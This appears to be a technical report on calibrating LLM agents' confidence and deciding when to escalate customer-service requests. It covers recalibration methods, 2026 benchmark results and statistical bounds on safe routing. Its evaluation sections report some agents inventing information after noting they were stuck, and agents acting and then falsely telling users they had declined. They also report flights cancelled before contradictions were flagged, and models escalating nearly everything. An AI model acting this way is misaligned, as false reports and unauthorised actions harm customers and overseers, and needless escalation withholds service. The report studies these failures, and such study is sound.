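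For agents that work in many steps, calibration also depends on the step's position in the task. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found overconfidence late in the tasks that didn't show up when they pooled all the steps. They also point out that calibrating each step doesn't guarantee a calibrated score for the whole task. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds 59% of the time. If the errors all fall in the same runs, it succeeds 90% of the time. An operator can't tell from the steps alone how the errors are distributed, so they need to check the final score separately against whole tasks.

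### Where the score comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how confident it is, which works with any model and adds only a few words to each reply. The scores are often poor. In Hayes and colleagues' test, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.610 before recalibration. Lin and colleagues found that it didn't consistently beat a baseline based only on the number of steps the agent had taken. The scores can also be coarse, with as few as five distinct values for one system in *READY or Not*, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. With copies of Gemma on math problems, using the answer from the most confident copy was right 36.2% of the time, while picking a copy at random would have been right 47.4% of the time.

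Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each piece of text as it writes. A system can average them over the last step or the whole task. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) compares both averages with stated confidence and with its own method, which calculates 48 features from the token probabilities across the agent's steps. These include how confidence changes between steps, how erratic it is within a step, and how many steps the agent took. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines the features into one score. The table gives the AUROC on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE).

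| Source of confidence | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.699 | 0.614 | 0.604 |
| Token probabilities, all steps | 0.692 | 0.649 | 0.551 |
| Features along the path | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

The path features rank results best on all three sets, though only slightly on HLE. On HLE, ECE fell from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031, while AUROC rose by 0.03. Most of the drop in ECE must come from lowering confidence overall on questions the agent usually gets wrong. An operator would get a much better calibrated score, but only a slightly better choice of which cases the agent should keep.

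Token probabilities also become more informative as an answer progresses. Shaikh tested them on 257 programming tasks, of which the small model solved 62.3%. A score based on their running averages had an AUROC of 0.51 near the start of an answer and 0.76 at the end. In part of the middle, the model's momentary uncertainty was lower on failing answers than on successful ones. An agent that issues a refund halfway through a task would have to act on the weaker, earlier score. Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so their users can't use them.

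Measuring agreement across repeated runs doesn't require that access. The system runs the same request several times and treats frequent answers as more reliable. In Pishehvar and colleagues' test, disagreement among ten answers detected the small model's errors well. But Hayes and colleagues found that several such methods performed close to chance on a set of harder questions, even with samples taken directly from the model under test. Drawing more samples didn't help. The same methods worked on easy questions with short answers. One likely reason for the poor results on harder questions is that a model can make the same mistake every time, so its wrong answers agree. Repeated runs also multiply the cost, and the extra runs have to stop before any real action, since an agent can't repeat a cancellation to see whether the results match.

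A separate classifier can be trained on right and wrong answers to estimate the chance that an answer to a given question is right. Hayes and colleagues trained one, called Pinocchio, on 32,419 labeled answers from seven models. Its average AUROC was 0.814 on thirteen models outside its training data, compared with about 0.86 on the original seven. A general-purpose model asked to judge the answers scored only 0.532 on the main test, so the training matters more than having a second model check the answers. Pinocchio's score also depends on labels that identify the question's benchmark and the model that answered it. Without them its AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813, and a customer's message carries no benchmark label. Nobody has shown how well Pinocchio would do on refunds and cancellations.

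The remaining source is evidence about the case itself, such as whether a tool call failed or whether a document supports the answer. In Heo and colleagues' system, the LLM check that greatly improved the ranking rates how much the text supports each match, how much it contradicts the match, and whether it contains enough information to decide. A match with no support in the text gets a low score even if it appears in all five runs.

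Evidence can also replace a confidence threshold. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a support assistant for users of Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputers. When the assistant gives a poor answer, a list of rules assigns the failure to a cause, such as a missing document or a faulty tool. A judge model then searches the documents itself and may propose a different cause. The researchers used expert labels to test several policies for when the judge should overrule the rules.

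| Policy | Right on 99 development cases | Right on 45 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Never overrule | 73% | 64% |
| Overrule if the judge's confidence is at least 0.8 | 77% | 67% |
| Always overrule | 80% | 71% |
| Overrule if the rule relied on weak evidence | 81% | 71% |

The confidence threshold helped least of the policies that let the judge overrule the rules. The judge's confidence mostly reflected how much evidence was available, and it was often highest when the judge already agreed with the rules. It was therefore least informative when they disagreed, which was the only time it could change the outcome. The threshold and the better policies differed by only two of the 45 test cases, so this is weak evidence about the size of the difference. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that a confidence threshold beats a simple rule based on the evidence available to the agent.

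### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Both of the common recalibration methods start from labeled cases, each consisting of the agent's score and whether the result was right. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to them:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

The fitting procedure chooses the a and b that make the observed outcomes most probable. The operator then puts each new score through the formula. The number b shifts all the results up or down, and a stretches or compresses them. If a is positive, the curve is strictly increasing, so the ranking can't change. In Hayes and colleagues' test, Platt scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.034 and left the AUROC unchanged at 0.610.

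Temperature scaling is a simpler method than isotonic regression. It converts the confidence to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and divides the result by one fitted number. For the gpt-oss answers that number was 4.35, which turns a stated confidence of 0.99 into 0.74 and one of 0.90 into 0.62. Temperature scaling can only move all scores toward 0.5 or all of them away from it. It left an ECE of 0.142, compared with 0.008 for isotonic regression.

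Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve, only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of being right. It sorts the labeled cases by score and calculates the share that were right at each score. Wherever that share falls as the score rises, it merges the two neighboring groups and gives both their joint average. It repeats this until the shares never fall. Here is an example with 40 labeled cases:

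| Raw confidence | Right | Share right | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.90 |

The shares fall from 60% to 50%, so the method merges those groups into one with 11 right out of 20. Requests at 0.70 and 0.80 now have the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Isotonic regression is therefore not strictly increasing, and it can change the risk-coverage curve slightly. Merging can help if the original order was wrong. In Hayes and colleagues' test, it raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.610 to 0.644.

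Platt scaling fits only two parameters, so it should need fewer labels than isotonic regression. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated a risk score for agents' plans with 60 labeled cases. It used Platt scaling because isotonic regression might overfit such a small sample, although isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier score (0.038 against 0.041). Hayes and colleagues used 100 labeled cases to adapt Pinocchio to four unfamiliar models and repeated this on 25 random splits. ECE fell from 0.259 to 0.076 with Platt scaling and to 0.058 with isotonic regression. A hundred cases may be enough for either method to remove most of a large bias.

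Fine adjustments near a threshold take many more labeled results. If the agent is right on 90 of 100 labeled results that score about 0.90, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 82% to 95%. An operator couldn't tell from that interval whether to escalate such results or keep them. The labels also need to come from the service itself. Hayes and colleagues advise testing a score on a labeled sample from the intended deployment, recalibrating if only the probabilities are off, and retraining the classifier if the ranking has also worsened.

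### Labels come mostly from escalated cases

If the agent's drafts are on file, the operator in the running example can label all 300 escalated requests, but only the few of the 700 automatically resolved requests that draw a complaint. Nearly all the labeled requests therefore have scores below the threshold, but the operator most needs to know about the scores above it.

Suppose customers complain about 14 of the 35 wrong resolutions. An operator who counts every other automatic resolution as right will estimate the error rate at 2% when it is actually 5%. Recalibrating on these labels makes the scores too high, which lowers the effective threshold and lets more mistakes through. An operator who uses only confirmed labels has the opposite problem, because the only labeled cases above the threshold are the 14 wrong ones, so the agent's most confident resolutions appear to be its least accurate.

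Dropping the complaints doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining labels come only from escalated cases, which fall below the confidence threshold. Platt scaling has to extrapolate its curve above the threshold, and isotonic regression defines no value there. If the operator extends isotonic regression's last fitted value upward, and results just below the threshold were right 75% of the time, every confident result gets 0.75 and the agent escalates everything.

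The remedy is to audit a random sample of automatic resolutions. If the operator checks each with 10% probability, about 70 of the 700 get a label. Each audited case should count ten times in the recalibration because it represents ten automatic resolutions. Each escalated case should count once. The operator can check results near the threshold more often, as long as the weights reflect the different probabilities. Picking cases because they look suspicious doesn't work, since nobody knows how many unsuspicious cases each one represents.

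AskALCF lacked such a sample. After improvements, its diagnoses matched the experts' on 123 of 150 labeled cases, but the researchers had chosen those cases to cover different kinds of failure. They warn that this accuracy doesn't carry over to the other 2,024 cases in the data.

A study in another field suggests how much error can come from cases that a system doesn't flag. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audits labels that a language model gave to LinkedIn records for use in statistical analysis. Among 350 audited records, the model had missed 62 that it should have flagged and wrongly flagged 8. The misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the resulting bias (90% interval, 58% to 99%), so the next round of audits should cover unflagged records. After the researchers added a rule about location, the misses' share was 51%, and the advice was to audit both groups. The sizes won't carry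 over to customer service, but an operator who reviews only escalated requests will likewise not see the ones that the system should have escalated but didn't.

One week's audit is too small to estimate the error rate precisely. If 3 of 70 audited resolutions are wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 1% to 12%, so the operator has to combine several weeks of audits before recalibrating. At $5 a check, auditing 70 resolutions costs $350 for every 1,000 requests. If employees do the checks before the results take effect, they also prevent three or four mistakes that would cost about $175 in total. The auto-resolution rate then falls from 70% to 63%, because a person now reviews those 70 requests before they go through.

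## How well do current LLM agents judge when to escalate?

In many services the routing layer is only a line in the agent's instructions, so the model decides when to hand over a case. Several research groups tested this decision directly in 2026 and found that the models were usually much better at doing tasks than at recognizing which ones to escalate. The newest models have narrowed that gap sharply on one benchmark, but most published tests predate them.

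### Thresholds that nobody set

In spring 2026, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of real human decisions. In the main tests, a model had to predict whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a loan application succeeded, whether readers judged a comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer preferred. It then saw its prediction again and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

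Each case came with a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The hint indicated how likely the prediction was to be right, so the researchers could see how often an LLM escalated at each level of accuracy. The LLM's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
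|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A value above 100% means that the line the researchers fitted to the results never falls to 50%. By that line, the last two models would escalate more than half of their cases even with a hint that the prediction was certain.

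In the running example, where an escalation costs $5 and a mistake costs $50, the cheapest policy is to act only on predictions with at least a 90% chance of being right. GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick come close to this threshold, but only by luck, since nobody had told them the costs. GPT-5-mini would act on more than half of the predictions that have a 60% chance of being right, accepting an expected loss of $20 each time to save $5. The shop couldn't have guessed this from the model's size, because the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini is less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

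The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. Overconfident models did not always have low thresholds, since Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate and also one of the two highest thresholds.

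In this report's terms, the study measures each model's escalation threshold and calibration, and an operator would need to know both. It doesn't give a safe-routing rate. All the tasks were choices between two options, and a customer-service agent rarely gets a hint that states its accuracy on the case at hand.

### Noticing that something is missing

An agent may also have to discover partway through a task that it lacks a fact. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (April 2026) tested this in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 programming and database tasks. They chose tasks that leading models could already solve, then removed, blurred or contradicted three to five facts in each. One database task asks about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

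The agent could ask questions of a simulated colleague, played by a language model. The colleague supplied a missing fact if the question was about that fact, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. The researchers kept only tasks that reference models solved at most 5% of the time without asking, so the agent was unlikely to succeed by guessing.

Four leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when given every fact, but 4% to 24% when they had to notice missing facts and ask for them. These figures overstate how well the models would do in practice, since a customer normally gets only one attempt.

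The benchmark also reports what share of the gaps an agent asked about and what share of its questions were relevant. These are recall and precision for escalations caused by missing evidence, measured per gap instead of per request. Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 61% on database tasks and 35% on programming tasks, compared with 14% and 24% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Missing one gap is enough to spoil a task, so an agent that notices most gaps can still fail most tasks. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of noticing each of four gaps, it would notice all four in only 14% of attempts.

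Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. Opus 4.6's recall fell from 61% to 11% when it could read the description of a database task but not open the database. A routing layer that acts as soon as a request arrives has the same limitation.

Opus 4.6 also didn't always ask for help when it noticed a problem. On database tasks with no colleague available, there were 20 failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or invented information. In 9 of them, its reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck, but it submitted an answer anyway. With a colleague available, it still did this in 8 of 20 such failures.

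### Results for the newest models

The company behind the benchmark keeps testing new models. The table compares the paper's results with those on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, as of December 5, 2026. Both columns give the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts when it could ask questions.

| Model | Paper | Leaderboard, December 2026 |
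|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 65% |
| Grok 4.7 | | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | 77% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | | 80% |

Some older models score 10 to 15 points higher on the leaderboard than in the paper, and Scale Labs doesn't explain why. A change in the test setup may account for part of the rise, but the best new models still score about 40 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard. Better programming skills can't explain much of that lead, because the older models already solved most of the tasks when given all the facts. The newest models must be detecting many more of the missing facts.

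There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained their models on them or on similar ones. Second, the leaderboard ranks models only by how many tasks they solve, which doesn't measure escalation precision. A model could rank very high even if it asked its colleague 50 questions per task and saved the colleague no time.

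### Cases that the rules leave open

Some cases stay uncertain even after an agent gathers more information. Minnesota requires hospitals to report 29 kinds of adverse event, such as certain serious errors in care, but some incidents fall into gaps or contradictions in the policy. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on such incidents in June 2026. The models could ask for more facts before they had to classify each incident as reportable, not reportable or uncertain. "Uncertain" meant passing the incident to a human reviewer.

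Of the 5,074 synthetic cases, 257 had no right answer under the policy, so the model should have escalated them. On ordinary cases with all the facts, GPT-5 scored 97.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 97.8%. But GPT-5.5 escalated 66.5% of the undecidable cases while GPT-5 escalated only 7.8%, a difference that a test of ordinary cases alone would have missed.

These percentages are escalation recall if only undecidable cases count as needing a human. The paper also reports F1, which combines precision and recall. If the F1 score covers all 5,074 cases, we can use it to estimate how the models do on the other measures.

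| Model | Escalation recall | Escalation precision | Safe-routing rate | Auto-resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 99% | 95% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 85% | 96% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57% | 57% | 94% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 8% | 36% | 91% | 99% |

The safe-routing rates are close because only 5% of the cases are undecidable. Raising recall on those cases from 8% to 67% improves the overall rate by just three points. A hospital that compared only safe-routing rates would see little reason to prefer GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.7, even though almost all of GPT-5.5's escalations were necessary and over 40% of Opus 4.7's were not.

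When the models failed to escalate, they mostly called the incident reportable. Han and colleagues warn that such false alarms could overwhelm safety managers. Dismissing an incident seems worse, because it may then never reach anyone. GPT-5.5 dismissed about 3 of the 257 undecidable cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 28, although their recall was nearly the same.

Two patient-safety experts reviewed 30 of the undecidable cases and agreed that all 30 were ambiguous. However, the 257 cases come from only 11 templates, which the researchers filled in with details from different incident reports. A model that handles one template incorrectly could get about 23 cases wrong, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

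### A second check for missing evidence

The basic version of Akhtyamov's simulated credit pipeline (October 2026) often decided cases without the necessary evidence. Another version adds a judging layer that looks for errors in the first result and tries to correct them.

| | Basic version | With judging layer |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidable cases decided anyway | 55.1% | 6.5% |
| False alarms in compliance checks | 22.5% | 5.0% |
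| Compliance problems missed | 15.3% | 3.5% |
| Hallucinations | 2.6% | 0.6% |

Escalation recall on cases with missing evidence is one minus the silent-decision rate in the first row, so it rose from 44.9% to 93.5%. As a share of all cases, silent decisions fell from about 8.6% to 1.0%. The layer did more than make the pipeline flag fewer customers, which alone would have reduced false alarms but increased missed problems.

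These improvements essentially reproduce an assumption about the judging layer. Neither that layer nor the pipeline's agent is a language model. Akhtyamov assumed that the layer detects 85% of errors and corrects 92% of those, which removes 78% of errors. In the results, false alarms fell by 78%, and missed problems and hallucinations fell by 77%.

The simulation shows how much a good judging layer could help, but not whether anyone can build one. Hayes and colleagues found that a general-purpose model was barely better than chance at judging whether answers were right. Checking whether a required document has arrived should be much easier. The reported measures also leave out needless escalations, so the layer's escalation precision is unknown.

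### Does a more capable model escalate better?

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, so the agent should complete one and hold back on the other. Holding back means refusing or asking for clarification, so it is broader than escalation. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25% right.

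The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and stopped on 59.1% of the tasks where they should have stopped. The second figure is similar to escalation recall. Missing evidence, excessive risk and a lack of suitable tools all counted as reasons to stop.

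A model that completed the first task in a pair was no more likely to hold back on the second, and if anything slightly less likely. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back.

The models also did not take more care when their actions had consequences. They held back correctly on 58.5% of tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only called for information. This supports fixed rules for serious actions, because an operator can't assume that a model will be more cautious when the stakes are higher.

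Some models also stopped too late. In one case, seven models canceled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of all runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user that it had declined or needed clarification. In another 17.8%, it took no harmful action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong, which would leave a customer with no result and no employee working on the case.

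Capability seems to improve calibration, but it improves the ranking of results less reliably. In March 2026, Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* listed 13 customer-service agents tested on 26 airline tasks. Their accuracy ranged from 32% to 83%, and their calibration scores, where higher is better, rose almost in step with accuracy, from 0.39 to 0.93. The rise in calibration is partly automatic, since an agent that always claims to be 90% sure becomes better calibrated as its accuracy approaches 90%.

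AUROC, which measures that ranking, averaged 0.62 for the seven most accurate agents and 0.50 for the other six. One agent with 81% accuracy scored only 0.52, which is close to chance. Switching to that agent would give an operator fewer wrong results, but its confidence would hardly help the operator decide which results to send to a person. The individual scores are rough because there were so few tasks.

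*NFTBench* (November 2026), a small test of transactions with NFTs (digital tokens that record ownership of an item), shows that recent models still differ widely. Ten of 15 models solved at most three of the ten synthetic tasks that required asking for clarification, while twelve solved more than 70% of the synthetic tasks they could simply carry out. GPT-6.1 Sol solved eight of the ten clarification tasks, and GPT-6 Luna solved three.

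The older open model gpt-oss-120b solved five, more than GPT-6 Luna, but it completed only 19% of the tasks it could have carried out, so it may simply have been bad at taking action.

A model's skill at tasks does not reliably predict how well it judges when to escalate. The December leaderboard shows that new models can be much better at both, but an operator still has to test escalation separately.

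### Do better instructions solve the problem?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how bad mistakes are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence saying that acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which means the model should act only when its answer is more than 75% likely to be right. They also tried letting the models reason for longer. The table shows how often each model then made the better choice between acting and escalating.

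| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen gained almost nothing from reasoning alone or from a prompt sentence stating the costs alone, but it gained nearly 17 points from both together. With reasoning, Qwen made more accurate predictions but escalated less, so it acted too often until the prompt stated the costs. GPT-5-mini gained 11 points from the cost sentence alone, though it always reasons a little before it answers. The tests with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so the exact gains are uncertain.

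These percentages, like the 98% that Yarullin reports for Fin, don't distinguish missed escalations from needless ones. Even in the best result, the model got about one decision in eight wrong, although it had both the costs and a hint about its accuracy.

A general instruction to ask for help had little effect on the models of early 2026. According to Scale Labs, the agents in HiL-Bench were told in their prompt that a knowledgeable person was available and that they should ask whenever they couldn't find the information themselves.

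Carefully tuned instructions can do much more, but the gain depends on the software around the model. Scale Labs' *HiL-Dynamics*, available by May 2026, reports that tuned instructions raised the success rate of OpenAI's coding agent Codex on HiL-Bench from 7% to 53%. The same tuning raised the rate for Anthropic's Claude Code only from 3% to 15%. A company that switches agents but keeps its old prompt could lose most of the benefit without noticing, so it should repeat its tests after every switch.

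A separate component with a narrow task may be more dependable than an instruction. The handoff detector in *Helping Customers in Distress* (May 2026) did well in the tests described earlier, but it only has to detect a limited set of warning signs, whereas the missing facts in HiL-Bench could be almost anything.

### Does training carry over to new tasks?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that used the accuracy given in the hint to calculate the expected cost of acting, then compared it with the cost of escalating. The training examples covered hotel bookings, loans and toxic comments, and the cost of a mistake ranged from 2 to 50 times the cost of an escalation. With the hint available, the trained model chose the option with the lower expected cost in 98% to 100% of cases. It also scored 100% on film preferences, which were not in its training data.

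Without the hint, the model was right about 84% of the time on hotel bookings and loans, but it was making up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculating correctly from it.

Most of the decisions didn't require a good estimate of accuracy. The six cost ratios in the test give thresholds of 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 90%, 95% and 98%. A model that assumed 80% accuracy for every case would act at the first two and escalate at the other four. This is usually the lower-cost choice at the extreme ratios. At a ratio of four, where the threshold is 75% and the true accuracy matters more, the trained model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

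The training therefore taught the model to apply a threshold, but not to estimate its own accuracy. An operator could apply the same threshold with a line of code. The hard part is still getting a calibrated score that separates correct answers from incorrect ones well.

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B in a different skill, noticing gaps and asking about them. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives points for good behavior. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

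After training on 120 tasks, the model had higher recall and precision on 30 new tasks of the same kind and solved more of them. Training only on database tasks also made the model better at asking for help on programming tasks, and training only on programming tasks did the same for database tasks. This is better evidence of transfer than the cost-calculation study, because the model got no hint about how likely it was to be wrong. However, both kinds of task came from the same benchmark, and the simulated colleague behaved the same way in both. Nobody has shown that the skill would transfer to refunds and cancellations.

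Training a model in a subject doesn't automatically make it better at judging when to escalate. In Han and colleagues' test, three medically trained models escalated at most 2.3% of the undecidable cases and asked no questions in about 99% of the cases with missing facts. Han and colleagues suspect that the models' medical training rewarded confident answers in a single turn.

The training rewards also set a threshold for asking. A relevant question adds 0.3 and an irrelevant one subtracts 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, even before counting the final reward. That threshold may suit a programmer who can answer in a few seconds. If each question interrupted a doctor, the developer would need a larger penalty for irrelevant questions, or the model would learn to ask too often.

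## Can a minimum level of safe routing be guaranteed before deployment?

An operator can guarantee a safe-routing rate of 100% by escalating every request. It is harder to let the agent keep some requests and still promise that it will mishandle at most, say, 5% of them. The operator can use statistics to support such a promise before launch if there are enough labeled cases and future requests resemble them.

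A good test score alone doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safe routing. At the middle setting in the running example, the agent got 35 of 700 automatic resolutions wrong, or 5%. An agent with a true error rate of 6% would do at least that well in about 15% of such tests.

The operator may also have picked the threshold because it looked good on those cases. Uddin and Bauer tested this common practice on math problems, with a target of at most 30% violations among the questions the cheap model handled. The loosest threshold that met the target on one set of questions led to 31.7% violations on the next. Their stricter method, which requires a safety margin, stayed within the target.

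### An upper bound on the error rate

The operator first sets aside labeled cases that were not used to train the agent, build its confidence score or list the candidate thresholds. Before launch, these can be past requests that employees have resolved, for which the agent drafts results without acting on them. For a given threshold, the operator counts the accepted cases, n, and the wrong results among them, k.

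The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, turns these counts into an upper limit U on the true error rate. U is the error rate at which a result this good or better would have only a small probability δ:

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × U^i × (1 − U)^(n − i) = δ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases are wrong. The operator chooses δ, the accepted risk that the bound is too low, usually 5% or 10%. With δ at 5%, the bound for 35 errors in 700 cases is 6.6%.

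A bound on selective risk gives a bound on the safe-routing rate through the formula from earlier:

safe-routing rate ≥ 1 − auto-resolution rate × U = 1 − 0.70 × 0.066 = 95.4%

| | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong among those resolved alone | 10 of 500 | 35 of 700 | 100 of 850 |
| Selective risk in the test | 2.0% | 5.0% | 11.8% |
| Upper bound on selective risk | 3.4% | 6.6% | 13.7% |
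| Lower bound on safe-routing rate | 98.3% | 95.4% | 88.3% |

The formula treats the auto-resolution rate as known. An operator can avoid that assumption by applying the bound directly to the 35 mistakes among all 1,000 requests, which also gives 95.4%.

With the middle setting, the operator can promise that at least 95% of all requests will avoid a wrong automatic resolution, but not that at most 5% of automatic resolutions will be wrong. To support the second promise, the agent could have made no more than 25 mistakes in its 700 automatic resolutions.

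### How many labeled cases does a promise need?

When the test finds no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − U)^n = δ. To support an error rate under a tolerance α, the operator needs

n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

For a 5% tolerance and 95% confidence, n is 59. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time would get 59 cases in a row right with a probability of 0.95^59, or 4.8%. For a 1% tolerance, n is 299. Each error in the test raises the requirement:

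| Errors found | Accepted cases needed for 5% | Accepted cases needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 |

These counts include only accepted cases, so if half of all requests pass the threshold, the operator needs about twice as many requests in the test. The number needed also grows quickly as the agent's error rate approaches the tolerance. If the agent gets 4% of its test cases wrong, the operator needs about 1,350 accepted cases to support a guarantee of at most 5% errors.

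### Trying several thresholds

The calculation so far assumes that the operator tests one threshold. An operator who tests 20 and keeps the loosest that passes is more likely to accept an unsafe one by chance. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that if all N thresholds are unsafe and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − δ)^N. For 20 thresholds and a δ of 5%, that is 64%. Real thresholds share most of their cases, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

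*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes two remedies. One, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With three thresholds, each gets a δ of 1.7%, and the bound for the strict setting rises from 3.4% to 3.8%. The operator can then use the loosest threshold that passes.

The other remedy is fixed-sequence testing, which runs every test at the full δ but requires the operator to fix the order of the tests before looking at the labels. The operator starts with the strictest threshold, moves to looser ones as long as each passes, and stops at the first failure. With a 5% tolerance in the running example, the strict setting passes at 3.4% and the middle one fails at 6.6%, so the operator uses the strict setting and never tests the loose one. No further correction is needed because an unsafe threshold can be chosen only if the first unsafe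 one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

The Bonferroni correction can make a guarantee much harder to obtain. In *Risk-Calibrated Intent Routing for Conversational AI via Signed Lexical Evidence*, Cheng, Yang and Lin (2026) tested up to 51 thresholds for a system that identifies what a customer wants. For a 2% tolerance, the correction requires at least 343 accepted cases with no errors, compared with 149 for a single threshold. On the HWU64 dataset, switching to fixed-sequence testing raised the share of requests the system could accept from 62.9% to 69.2%.

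Both remedies use only the order of the confidence scores, so the scores don't have to be calibrated. Treating them as probabilities is much riskier. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested language models that compare answers, with a target for how often they should agree with people. On two of the four datasets, a threshold that treated the scores as probabilities never met the target in 1,000 random splits. The paper's own method, which tests thresholds on 500 labeled cases, did far better. It was meant to meet the target in at least 90% of splits, but on two datasets it did so in only 51.6% and 79.2%.

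### Which targets are within reach?

More labeled cases can't rescue a target that the agent's confidence score is too weak to meet. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, derive a condition for this. If π is the share of all requests that would be safe to automate, some threshold must satisfy

share of safe requests accepted / share of unsafe requests accepted ≥ (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα)

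In the running example, π is 0.80, because the agent would get 80% of requests right. For a tolerance of 5%, the right-hand side is 4.75, so the routing layer has to accept right results at a rate at least 4.75 times the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The middle setting accepts 83.1% of right results and 17.5% of wrong ones, a ratio of exactly 4.75. The strict setting also meets the requirement, with a ratio of 12.25, but the loose one doesn't, with a ratio of 1.9. For a tolerance of 1%, the required ratio is almost 25, which none of the three settings meets.

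The required ratio depends heavily on how often the agent is right. For a 5% tolerance, an agent that is right 98% of the time needs a ratio of 0.39, so it meets the target without routing, while one that is right half the time needs a ratio of 19. An operator can calculate the required ratio from a rough estimate of the agent's accuracy before spending money on a routing layer.

Uddin and Bauer did so for ten cheap models, with GPT-4 as the expensive one. The required ratio ranged from 0.17 for Claude 2 on school math, with a 30% tolerance, to 10.92 for Code Llama 34B on exam questions from many subjects, with a 20% tolerance. The middle setting meets the condition exactly but still fails the 5% test, because the bound also requires a margin for chance.

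### Do the promises hold in tests?

Uddin and colleagues tested their method on 35 datasets, sending each case to either a simple decision tree or a model made of 1,500 trees. They used six definitions of an acceptable loss in accuracy and set δ at 10%. Among the combinations of dataset and definition where the method sent anything to the simple model, it exceeded a 20% target 12% of the time, a 10% target 21% of the time and a 5% target 36% of the time.

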